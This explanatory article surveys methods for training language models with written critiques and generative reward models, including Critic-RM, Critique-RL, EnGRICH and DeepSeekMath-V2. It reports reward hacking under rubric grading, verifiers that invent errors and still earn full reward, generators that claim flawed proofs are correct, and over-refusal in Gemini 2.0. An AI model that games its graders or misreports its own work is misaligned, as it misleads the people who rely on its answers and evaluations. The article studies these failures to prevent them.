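When a reward model outputs only a number, a developer can't see why an answer got a low score, and the model makes little use of its ability to reason in words. A generative reward model first writes an analysis, then uses it to score the answer or choose between two answers. For the "/safedir" function, the model could write that the code accepts a similarly named directory, and its score would then depend on both that sentence and the code.

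A developer can ask a chatbot for a critique and a grade, but models without special training are often poor judges. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Critic-RM, a method from Meta that trains a reward model on critiques it wrote itself. The method starts with pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. People chose the better answer in most pairs. For math problems, the researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

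The model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade for the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the grades and dropped any pair in which the rejected answer scored at least as high as the preferred one. If the preferred answer averaged 6.8 and the rejected one 7.4, for example, the critiques had probably missed something important. The researchers then improved the remaining critiques in one of two ways. Either the model graded its own critiques and the researchers kept the best two for each answer, or the model summarized the points that several critiques shared.

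Critic-RM has to learn both to write critiques and to predict scores, so its training combines two penalties:

total loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × reward loss

The critique loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the selected critiques. The reward loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each answer's score also depends on its critique. During the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, which gradually shifts training toward the reward loss. The researchers chose this order because training on many critiques helps the model, but reward models tend to overfit when they train on the same pairs more than once. Keeping λ constant or reversing the order gave worse results.

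RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Critic-RM scored 89.6 percent with summarized critiques and 90.5 percent with ranked ones, compared with 86.4 percent for a standard reward model trained on the same pairs. The ranked version reached 91.0 percent when it wrote 32 critiques of each answer and averaged the resulting scores. Much of the improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8 to about 94 percent, while accuracy on the easier chat questions fell slightly. Nemotron-RM, a much larger model that outputs only scores without writing critiques, reached 92.0 percent.

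Beyond these gains in judging, Yu and colleagues used Critic-RM to pick the best of 16 answers, and it picked better ones than the standard reward model did. Its critiques also helped a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, correct its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B reached about 74 percent accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks with these critiques, compared with 67 percent with critiques from the untrained 70B model.

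Critic-RM's main filter checks only whether the grades agree with the known preference, so a critique can praise the better answer for a bad reason and still pass. CriticGPT's training dealt with this by having labelers read and rank the critiques, which is expensive.

### Grading critiques by the revisions they lead to

A cheaper way to check a critique is to see whether another model can use it to improve the answer. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this check in a method called MultiCritique. The paper says that, unlike CriticGPT, the method needs no human annotation and can therefore be used on a larger scale.

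Four models, including GPT-4, each critiqued about 32,000 answers, listing the flaws in each answer with their location, severity and a suggested fix. GPT-4 then sorted these reports of flaws into quality categories and combined the good reports into a final critique. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the final critiques. People had defined the categories and decided how serious each kind of mistake was, but nobody labeled the individual critiques.

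For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GPT-4 to sort critiques into better and worse ones, then paired them. Because GPT-4 could be wrong, four small models each revised the answer eight times under both critiques. The researchers kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. They checked revised math answers directly and used an existing reward model for other tasks.

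MultiCritique raised the small model's score on CriticBench, a test of whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, from 24.7 to 75.7, close to GPT-4's 78.8. Nearly all of this gain came from the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the text of the critiques, raising GPT-4's rating of them from 5.71 to 6.07 out of 10. Without the revision check, the rating fell to 4.84.

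In *Critique-RL* (2026), Xi, Huang and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance trained a critic with rewards based on the revisions that followed its critiques. They used math problems with known answers. One model, the actor, solves a problem. The critic labels the solution right or wrong and gives advice, and the actor tries again. This training changes only the critic.

The obvious reward is 1 if the actor's second answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With this reward, critics became too cautious. They seldom led the actor to change a right answer to a wrong one, but they also fixed few wrong answers. Subtracting the first answer's score didn't help, because the critic can't change the first answer, so both rewards favor the same critiques for any given answer.

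The researchers also tried a reward that gives 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the second answer is wrong. Critics trained with this reward became too aggressive. They fixed more wrong answers, but didn't do enough to stop the actor from changing right answers to wrong ones.

Simple arithmetic helps explain both failures. Suppose a critic's advice to change an answer is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Under the simple reward, the critic gains by advising a change only if the answer is less than 50 percent likely to be right. On GSM8K, the smaller of the two actors in the main experiments got about 66 percent of its first answers right, so a critic that can't tell which ones are right does best by approving everything. Under the other reward, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so the critic gains by advising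 a change unless the answer is more than 83 percent likely to be right. The same critic would then do best by objecting to everything.

A critic escapes this problem by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, and revision rewards didn't teach that well. As training went on, critics got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognizing the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore divided the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer is correct, and its advice doesn't matter. In the second, its reward is:

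revision correct (1 or 0) + 0.2 × verdict correct (1 or 0)

A further penalty discourages the critic from drifting too far from the model produced by the first stage. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Critic | Actor's accuracy | Critic's correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers only) | 45.7% | n/a |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
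| Rewarded only for revisions | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The critic improved most over the other critics at judging which first answers needed revision. Better judging led to better final answers, although the actor itself had learned nothing new and needed the critic's help every time. Wrong verdicts still lowered accuracy, which rose to 63.1 percent when the system used an answer key to decide which first answers to revise.

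No person reads the critiques in Critique-RL, and the training depends on an answer key. Essays and research reports have no such key. Developers can instead ask a judge model whether the revision is better, but a capable actor may improve its essay while ignoring the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a related problem. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques barely improved the revisions. The same critiques did improve the revisions when given to a larger actor.

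Kim and colleagues had a judge model read the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge gave a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on these scores was more useful to the actor than an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues also trained the actor to prefer its improved revisions to its first answers, and continued to adapt the critic as the actor changed. The actor's score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72. This gain is in the quality of the actor's answers, and no human readers were involved.

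### Critiques that teach the answering model

Critique-GRPO uses critiques to train the model that answers the questions, so that it later does better without a critic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, designed it to overcome a weakness of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a question, scores each one, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

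After ordinary training, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29 percent of its training questions in all four attempts. The researchers gave the model critiques of these failed answers and asked it to try again. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model solved 7 percent of these questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique written by another model, it solved 55 percent.

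When every answer in a group is wrong, Critique-GRPO has the model use critiques to revise its answers, then adds some revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. If a group has seven wrong answers and one correct revision, the average score is 1/8. The revision scores 7/8 above the average, so training makes it more likely. The algorithm treats the revision as an answer to the original question alone, because the finished model won't have a critique to work from.

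Zhang and colleagues use an idealized problem to explain why a detailed critique can help so much. Suppose a solution has five steps, with ten options for each. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the model may have to try 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the model can solve one step at a time and needs at most about 5 × 10 = 50 attempts. Real critiques are less reliable, and the researchers counted only about 60 percent of the step-by-step critiques as valid.

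Across eight tests of math, science and general reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.66 percent accuracy with the best method that used only scores and 47.08 percent with Critique-GRPO. The stronger Qwen3-8B averaged 64.46 and 68.26 percent, respectively. It did almost as well, averaging 68.13 percent, when it critiqued its own answers during training.

The detail in the critiques accounts for only part of the gain. With critiques that contained only a right-or-wrong verdict, Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.62 percent. The researchers also tested the method by adding its parts one at a time. Including a randomly chosen revision raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. The remaining 3.1 points came from a formula that gives more weight to the parts of a revision that the model was unlikely to write. Critiques produced the unusual solutions, but the model learned much less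 from those solutions without the extra weight.

No one reads the critiques in Critique-GRPO either. The method improves a model's answers but doesn't necessarily make it better at responding to criticism. Xu and colleagues compared it with their own method, ReCrit, which rewards a model for fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones. After receiving criticism, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 41.71 percent with Critique-GRPO, 40.54 percent with ordinary GRPO and 51.49 percent with ReCrit.

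### Right verdicts for poor reasons

By 2026, many developers trained generative reward models by showing them two answers and rewarding them for choosing the one people had preferred. The reward did not depend on whether the model's critique was accurate. Rewarding only the final answer works fairly well in math, because a model rarely gets the right answer by faulty reasoning. But a model choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing.

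Suppose a reward model identifies the important difference in 60 of 100 pairs and picks at random in the other 40. It will be right about 80 times, but a quarter of those verdicts, about 20, will be correct only by chance. Training will still reward the critiques it wrote in those cases.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Alibaba, 2026) compared models' critiques with reasons that people had written for the same choices. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a small model trained as a reward model. In one example, a model picked the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but said that both were factually correct and that the one it picked had a clearer structure. The human evaluator said that the other answer contained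 historical errors.

"Flawed" here means that a critique did not match the main points of the human one. A model might have a good reason that the person didn't mention, so the figures may overstate the problem. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of detecting bad critiques on 49 hand-labeled examples. GPT-5 mini was right 86 percent of the time when it compared a critique's main points with a human critique, but only 49 percent of the time when it had no human critique to compare. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that models needed human reasons to check other models' reasons.

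The researchers added this comparison to the reward. A reward model gets 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus for a right verdict if its main points sufficiently match the person's. The match depends on how many of the person's points the critique includes and how many of the critique's points the person also made. Counting only the person's points led to reward hacking. When the researchers also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, progress stalled later in training.

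Few datasets include written human critiques, so the researchers trained an additional model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for examples without them. The reward model's critiques changed as it learned, which made a fixed MetaRM less accurate, so the researchers kept updating MetaRM on the human-critiqued examples throughout training.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the paper gives an average accuracy of 64.8 percent on seven tests, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4. The same model averaged 61.6 percent when trained without the bonus, so the bonus improved judging by about two points. It had a larger effect on answers. The researchers used the two reward models to train two copies of another model, then had four leading models compare the copies' answers. The copy trained using the reward model with the bonus won 52 percent of the comparisons, the other copy won 39 percent,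 and the rest were ties.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem. Training reward models on verdicts alone made them agree less with people's reasons, while a reward that combined verdicts and reasons raised agreement from 25 to 37 percent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made more detailed use of human critiques. Their training data had 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. Another model turned each human critique into a rubric, in this case a list of points that a good critique of that pair should make. The researchers then trained one model to write such rubrics for new pairs and another to check critiques against them. The checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is:

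2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

If a critique matches three points and omits two, its score is 6/8, or 0.75. If it instead gets one of those two wrong, its score falls to 6/9, or about 0.67. The formula therefore penalizes a false statement more than an omission. As in the Alibaba method, the score counts only when the verdict is right.

The rubric also helps when every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong. The reward model then revises one of its critiques after seeing which points were missing or incorrect, much as the answering model does in Critique-GRPO. This feedback leaves out that the verdict was wrong, since the model could then just switch to the other answer. If the revised critique leads to the right verdict, it replaces the original in training.

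Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2 percent accuracy over seven tests when trained with EnGRICH, compared with 65.9 percent when trained on verdicts alone. Gemma3-12B averaged 70.3 and 67.4 percent, respectively. Li and colleagues also trained both models with the Alibaba method, which performed almost the same as training on verdicts alone, averaging 66.3 percent for Qwen3-4B and 67.2 percent for Gemma3-12B. The benefit of human reasons therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers use them.

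EnGRICH's critiques improved along with its verdicts. When the researchers removed the rubric score from Gemma's reward, the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17 to 26 percent. The researchers also used different versions of the Gemma reward model to train a small chatbot and tested how well it followed precise instructions. Its score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 percent with the reward model trained on verdicts alone, but rose to 87.1 percent with EnGRICH's.

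With CriticGPT, OpenAI tested having people read a model's critiques to help them judge answers. The Alibaba method and EnGRICH reverse this arrangement by having people write their own critiques, which a program compares with the model's. These people influence what the reward model treats as a good reason, but they don't check the individual critiques it writes during training.

### When a model learns to satisfy the rubric

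Even a grader that gives reasons is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a model may learn to score higher without improving its answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026) studied this problem with medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A grader model, or verifier, judged whether the answer met each criterion and explained its judgment. The reward was the share of the total weight that belonged to criteria the verifier judged as met.

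The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with two verifiers. The weak one, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent of both. The panel played no part in training and graded the answers separately, so the researchers could see when the model was earning credit it didn't deserve.

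They calculated the weighted share of criteria newly credited by the verifier since the previous check that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science, so most of the model's new credit by the end was undeserved. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

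The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. These mistakes affected the quality of the answers on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weak verifier did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended.

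The rubrics were incomplete, so a better verifier solved only part of the problem. The panel compared medical answers from the original model with answers from the one trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they did not. The table shows how their ratings without rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

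| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9 percent depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a model can gain points by adding material. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of criteria for accuracy or avoidance that they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

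The measured improvement in answering therefore depends on who measures it and how. No person read the verifier's explanations during training, and the final judges were also models, which may share some of the verifier's blind spots. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that doesn't establish that experts would also prefer the original model's answers overall. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. They suggest testing this by changing the weights, adding criteria for specific errors, or updating the rubrics as the model learns.

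## 2025 and 2026: released models graded by critics during training

Critic-RM, Critique-GRPO and EnGRICH were research projects that tested new ways of training with critiques. In 2025 and 2026, several developers reported that they had also used critics to grade their released models during training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the fullest account when it published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, in November 2025. The model's reward came from a verifier, a critic that lists the errors in a proof and then scores it. Moonshot AI and Google have described their methods more briefly, and OpenAI's methods are known mainly from press reports.

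### Grading proofs instead of answers

Developers had mostly trained math models by rewarding correct final answers, because a program can check those. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this isn't enough, because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no numerical answer. Models trained on final answers also often judged proofs to be valid when they had obvious logical flaws. Proof assistants such as Lean can check proofs with certainty, but only those written in a formal language, and DeepSeek wanted to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

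The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving, favoring olympiads and recent problems that explicitly asked for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. It tended to produce short ones with many mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- **1:** the proof is complete and clearly justifies every step.
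- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

A proof can't get a 1 if it relies on a published result without also proving that result.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no model solution to compare. It writes an analysis that summarizes any errors and ends with a score. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

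format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If an expert scored a proof 0.5, the verifier receives 1 for also scoring it 0.5 and 0.5 for calling it perfect.

### Invented errors that earned full reward

This reward depends on the verifier's score but not on the errors it lists. Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by x without showing that x isn't zero, and an expert gives it 0.5 because of that gap. The verifier could overlook the division, invent an arithmetic mistake somewhere else, give the proof 0.5 and earn the full reward. Generative reward models trained only on their verdicts have the same weakness.

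Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a second critic, called a meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analyses. Experts graded a set of those analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if every error it reports is false and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the reported errors are real, the wording is accurate and the score fits the errors. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

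The table shows the effect on analyses of the proof with the faulty division, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

| Verifier's analysis | Original reward | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the real gap, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the real gap and an invented error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports no errors, scores 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

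With the meta-verifier, a verifier earns a higher reward for missing the gap than for inventing an error, because the meta-verifier checks only whether the reported errors are real. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalizes the verifier for missing errors, and that comparison is coarse. If a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that finds one can still match the expert's score of 0 and earn the full reward.

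On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the increase may come from analyses that get higher grades without being more accurate. The average also includes analyses that reported no errors, which normally get full marks, so it doesn't mean that 96 percent of the reported errors were real. Grades from experts would have been better evidence, but Shao and colleagues don't report any for this comparison. Invented errors probably became less common, though it's hard to know by how much.

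The researchers trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert grades, so a single model could evaluate proofs and check evaluations.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting mistakes

Once DeepSeek had a verifier, it could train the generator, the model that writes the proofs. The simplest reward is the verifier's score, but a generator that can find its own mistakes can also fix them before it finishes. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, DeepSeek's generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. ChatGPT had similarly approved most of its wrong answers to math problems in the Self-Refine experiments.

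DeepSeek therefore made the generator's self-assessment part of its reward:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The proof score is the verifier's score for the proof. The self-assessment score is itself a product of two numbers:

self-assessment score = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the generator's analysis

The first number measures how closely the generator's rating of its proof matches the verifier's. The second is a grade for the written analysis under the meta-verifier's rules. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming the format is right and the analysis gets full marks.

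| Proof and self-assessment | Proof score | Self-assessment score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, assessed as correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor flaw, admitted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor flaw, claimed correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, admitted | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, claimed correct | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The generator gets 0.24 more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, but it can't gain by deliberately writing a bad proof and confessing. A correct proof earns at least 0.76 with a useless self-assessment, while a flawed proof earns at most 0.62. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing as many errors as possible before answering, as Shao and colleagues intended.

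Under this formula, a generator that is unsure of a proof scores better by calling it correct only when it is more likely than not to be correct. If the proof is correct with probability p and fatally flawed otherwise, calling it correct earns an average self-assessment score of p, while calling it fatally flawed earns at most 1 − p.

This method is only as reliable as the verifier. If the verifier overlooks a flaw, a generator that also overlooks it gets the full reward of 1, and one that points it out gets less. The reward is for agreeing with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. DeepSeek's instructions to the generator nevertheless warn, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" They also include the grading rules and describe a wrong proof presented as correct as the worst possible response.

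### From expert graders to automatic labels

DeepSeek alternated between training the verifier and training the generator. Each round first improved the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's saved state and trained it to write proofs. A better generator makes subtler mistakes, so the verifier needed new training data to keep up. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues raised the same concern about critics of summaries.

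At first, experts produced the data by reading and scoring proofs unaided. This took longer as the problems got harder and the errors became less obvious. The researchers then had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to point out possible errors for the experts to review. At this stage, the critiques were meant to help human labelers, as OpenAI had planned with CriticGPT. Shao and colleagues don't cite the CriticGPT paper, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence. They also don't report whether the analyses made the experts faster or more accurate.

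The researchers noticed that the experts were now reviewing reported errors, which is the meta-verifier's task. This is easier than finding errors from scratch, and models needed fewer examples to learn it. Since a model could do this work, DeepSeek automated it.

The automatic procedure starts with many independent analyses of the same proof. When an analysis reports errors, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm the errors. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported error is confirmed, the label is 1. Otherwise, the program discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

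For example, suppose that of eight analyses of a proof, five find no problems, one reports a missing detail and scores the proof 0.5, and two report a fatal gap and score it 0. If DeepSeek requires two valid analyses and the meta-verifier confirms both that found the gap, the proof is labeled 0. If the meta-verifier confirms only one, DeepSeek discards the proof or has an expert label it. Shao and colleagues don't give the numbers they used.

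Repetition helps because the verifier may catch a subtle error in one analysis and miss it in the next. If each analysis has an independent 20 percent chance of catching an error, at least one of 16 will catch it 97 percent of the time. But repetition also produces false alarms. If the verifier invents an error in 5 percent of its analyses of a correct proof, at least one of 16 will do so 56 percent of the time. Without the meta-verifier, sampling more analyses would cause many correct proofs to be rejected.

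The calculation overstates the chance of catching errors that the verifier can't detect. Every copy of the model misses the same errors, so running 16 analyses instead of one doesn't help find them. A proof with such an error would get a label of 1, and the next verifier would be trained on that label. Pooling several labelers' ratings also fails to catch errors that all of them miss.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the labels "aligned well with expert judgments." They don't say how many proofs the experts checked, how often they agreed with the labels, or whether the disagreements were mostly missed errors or false alarms. This is little detail for such an important step, since the final verifier learned what to accept from these labels and graded the generator.

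### How well the model did in November 2025

Experts did grade the finished model's proofs in three competitions. The results were very strong for the time.

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

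The two olympiad scores were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a competition for university students in North America, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. AI mathematics has since advanced from competition problems to some of the best-known open problems in the field.

The model also used critiques while solving the competition problems. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. In each round, it took the 64 proofs with the best average scores and paired each with eight analyses, preferring ones that reported errors. It then wrote a new proof from each of the 512 pairs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. The competition scores therefore reflect both the training and a very large amount of checking afterward.

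The competition results also provide some independent evidence that the verification works. For the problems that experts judged fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks, and for the others, the model had usually identified real flaws in its own work. This evidence is limited, however, because the three competitions had only 24 problems in total.

Other results in the paper were graded less independently. On 91 problems about as hard as those in China's national high school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. DeepSeek's final verifier graded all the proofs by majority vote over eight analyses, which gave an advantage to DeepSeekMath-V2, the only one of the three models trained to satisfy DeepSeek's verifiers. On a separate set of 60 problems, DeepSeek's own experts graded the model's proofs. On the basic half, it did better than a Google system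 that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, and on the advanced half it was competitive with that system.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Mathematical proofs are hard to grade, but experts largely agree on what makes one correct. There is less agreement about tasks such as creative writing. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a critic for such tasks when it trained Kimi K2, a general model released in July 2025. In announcing the model, the company contrasted math and competition coding, where a program can verify the result, with writing a research report, where it usually can't.

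For tasks without a verifiable result, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as the critic and ranks them by comparing pairs. Moonshot calls this a self-critique rubric reward. The critic uses three sets of written criteria. One set describes the basic values that Moonshot wants its assistant to have, and another is meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against its own judgment.

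A model that grades itself could drift toward whatever it already tends to write. Moonshot tried to limit this in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, it trained K2 to judge answers using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with K2's attempts at tasks whose results can be checked. If the critic ranks a wrong solution above a correct one, for instance, training can correct the mistake because the right answer is known.

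The idea is that a critic that gets better at judging math and code will also get better at judging essays. Moonshot says the method improved K2's creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding of what users want. But its account of the method doesn't compare the critic with one that went without these updates, so the transfer from math to essays remains an assumption. Recognizing a dull or misleading paragraph may take quite different skills from recognizing a wrong number.

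Moonshot also used a reward model trained to find factual claims that the available evidence doesn't support. Another check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. A language model also compared simulated tool-using sessions against rubrics, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones as training examples.

People gave K2's critic preferences and criteria, and the critic then ranked answers by itself, so the reward is an automated training signal. It is less clear whether the reward comes from critiques in the strict sense, because Moonshot describes rankings against criteria but doesn't say that the critic writes down specific flaws first.

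### Human and critic feedback in Gemini 2.5

Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models with a method that their technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback." Part of the reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, and the rest comes from the critic, a language model instructed to grade answers against a rubric.

The critic needs no new human data, and Google can revise its rubric without running the training again. This makes it easier to change what the reward favors. The earlier Gemini 2.0 models, for example, refused too many harmless requests. A developer would need people to compare a new set of answers to correct that through human preferences, but could start by adding a criterion about unnecessary refusals if using a critic.

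Gemini 2.5 did refuse less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.6 percent better than Gemini 1.5 Flash on Google's measure of helpfulness and instruction following, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash had scored 13.2 percent worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash also broke Google's content policies 8.2 percent less often than 1.5 Flash in tests with English text. But Google also changed its training data and fine-tuning, so these figures can't be credited to the critic. The figures come from automated evaluations, but people reviewed the content flagged as unsafe and concluded that the apparent losses in safety were either false alarms or not egregious.

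Google describes this critic in a section on safety training that also covers helpfulness. Elsewhere in the report, it says that its reinforcement learning more generally focused on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards", which suggests that models judged answers on other subjects too. Google doesn't describe those judges. It also doesn't say how much weight the critic had compared with the human preferences, or whether the critic wrote an explanation before giving a grade.

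The report credits one earlier method, but as an influence on the fine-tuning data, not on the critic. Google says that some of its methods for producing supervised fine-tuning examples were "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI," and that people also revised some of the responses.

### How far the practice has spread

DeepSeek soon applied its proof verifier's methods to a broader model. Speciale, an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, used the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 to improve its proofs (DeepSeek, 2025). Speciale trained only on reasoning tasks and also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

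DeepSeek trained the main version of V3.2 with fixed rules, such as whether the outcome was correct, on reasoning tasks and on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. For general tasks, where it had no rule to apply, DeepSeek used a critic, a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt.

DeepSeek-V4 came out on April 24, 2026 (Hugging Face, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judgments together. DeepSeek wanted this to work with very little human labeling. As with K2, the same model writes and judges, so a weakness in its knowledge could affect both.

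*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds criteria of this kind in the reports on the Chinese models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3. It notes that developers often document these practices only in part. According to the survey, rubrics are most useful when a task calls for partial credit, or for qualities such as safety or a clear explanation. In math and code, checking answers with a program takes fewer resources and is less subjective.

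Limits on compute may also affect how closely a critic examines an answer. A developer can ask the judge about each criterion separately or about all of them at once. For eight answers and ten criteria, the first method takes 80 calls to the judge and the second takes eight. The survey also suggests averaging the reward over several plausible rubrics, so that a model gains less by exploiting a gap in one of them. This proposal is untested and would require more compute.

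### Reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, press reports described a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, in which one language model checks and grades another model's answers, using various sources to research them. Even then, it was unclear how the system worked in detail.

OpenAI had a reason to want a grader that could handle ordinary questions, because it would let the company use reinforcement learning on more of what people ask a chatbot. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that OpenAI had trouble turning a gain in reasoning into a better product. When its researchers made a chat version of o3, a model that does better with more time to think, most of the published improvement disappeared, according to two people who worked on it. The researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help.

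Some readers guessed from secondhand reports that OpenAI also used the universal verifier to achieve its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek reached the same standard with a trained verifier, so the method is possible, but this doesn't show that OpenAI used it.

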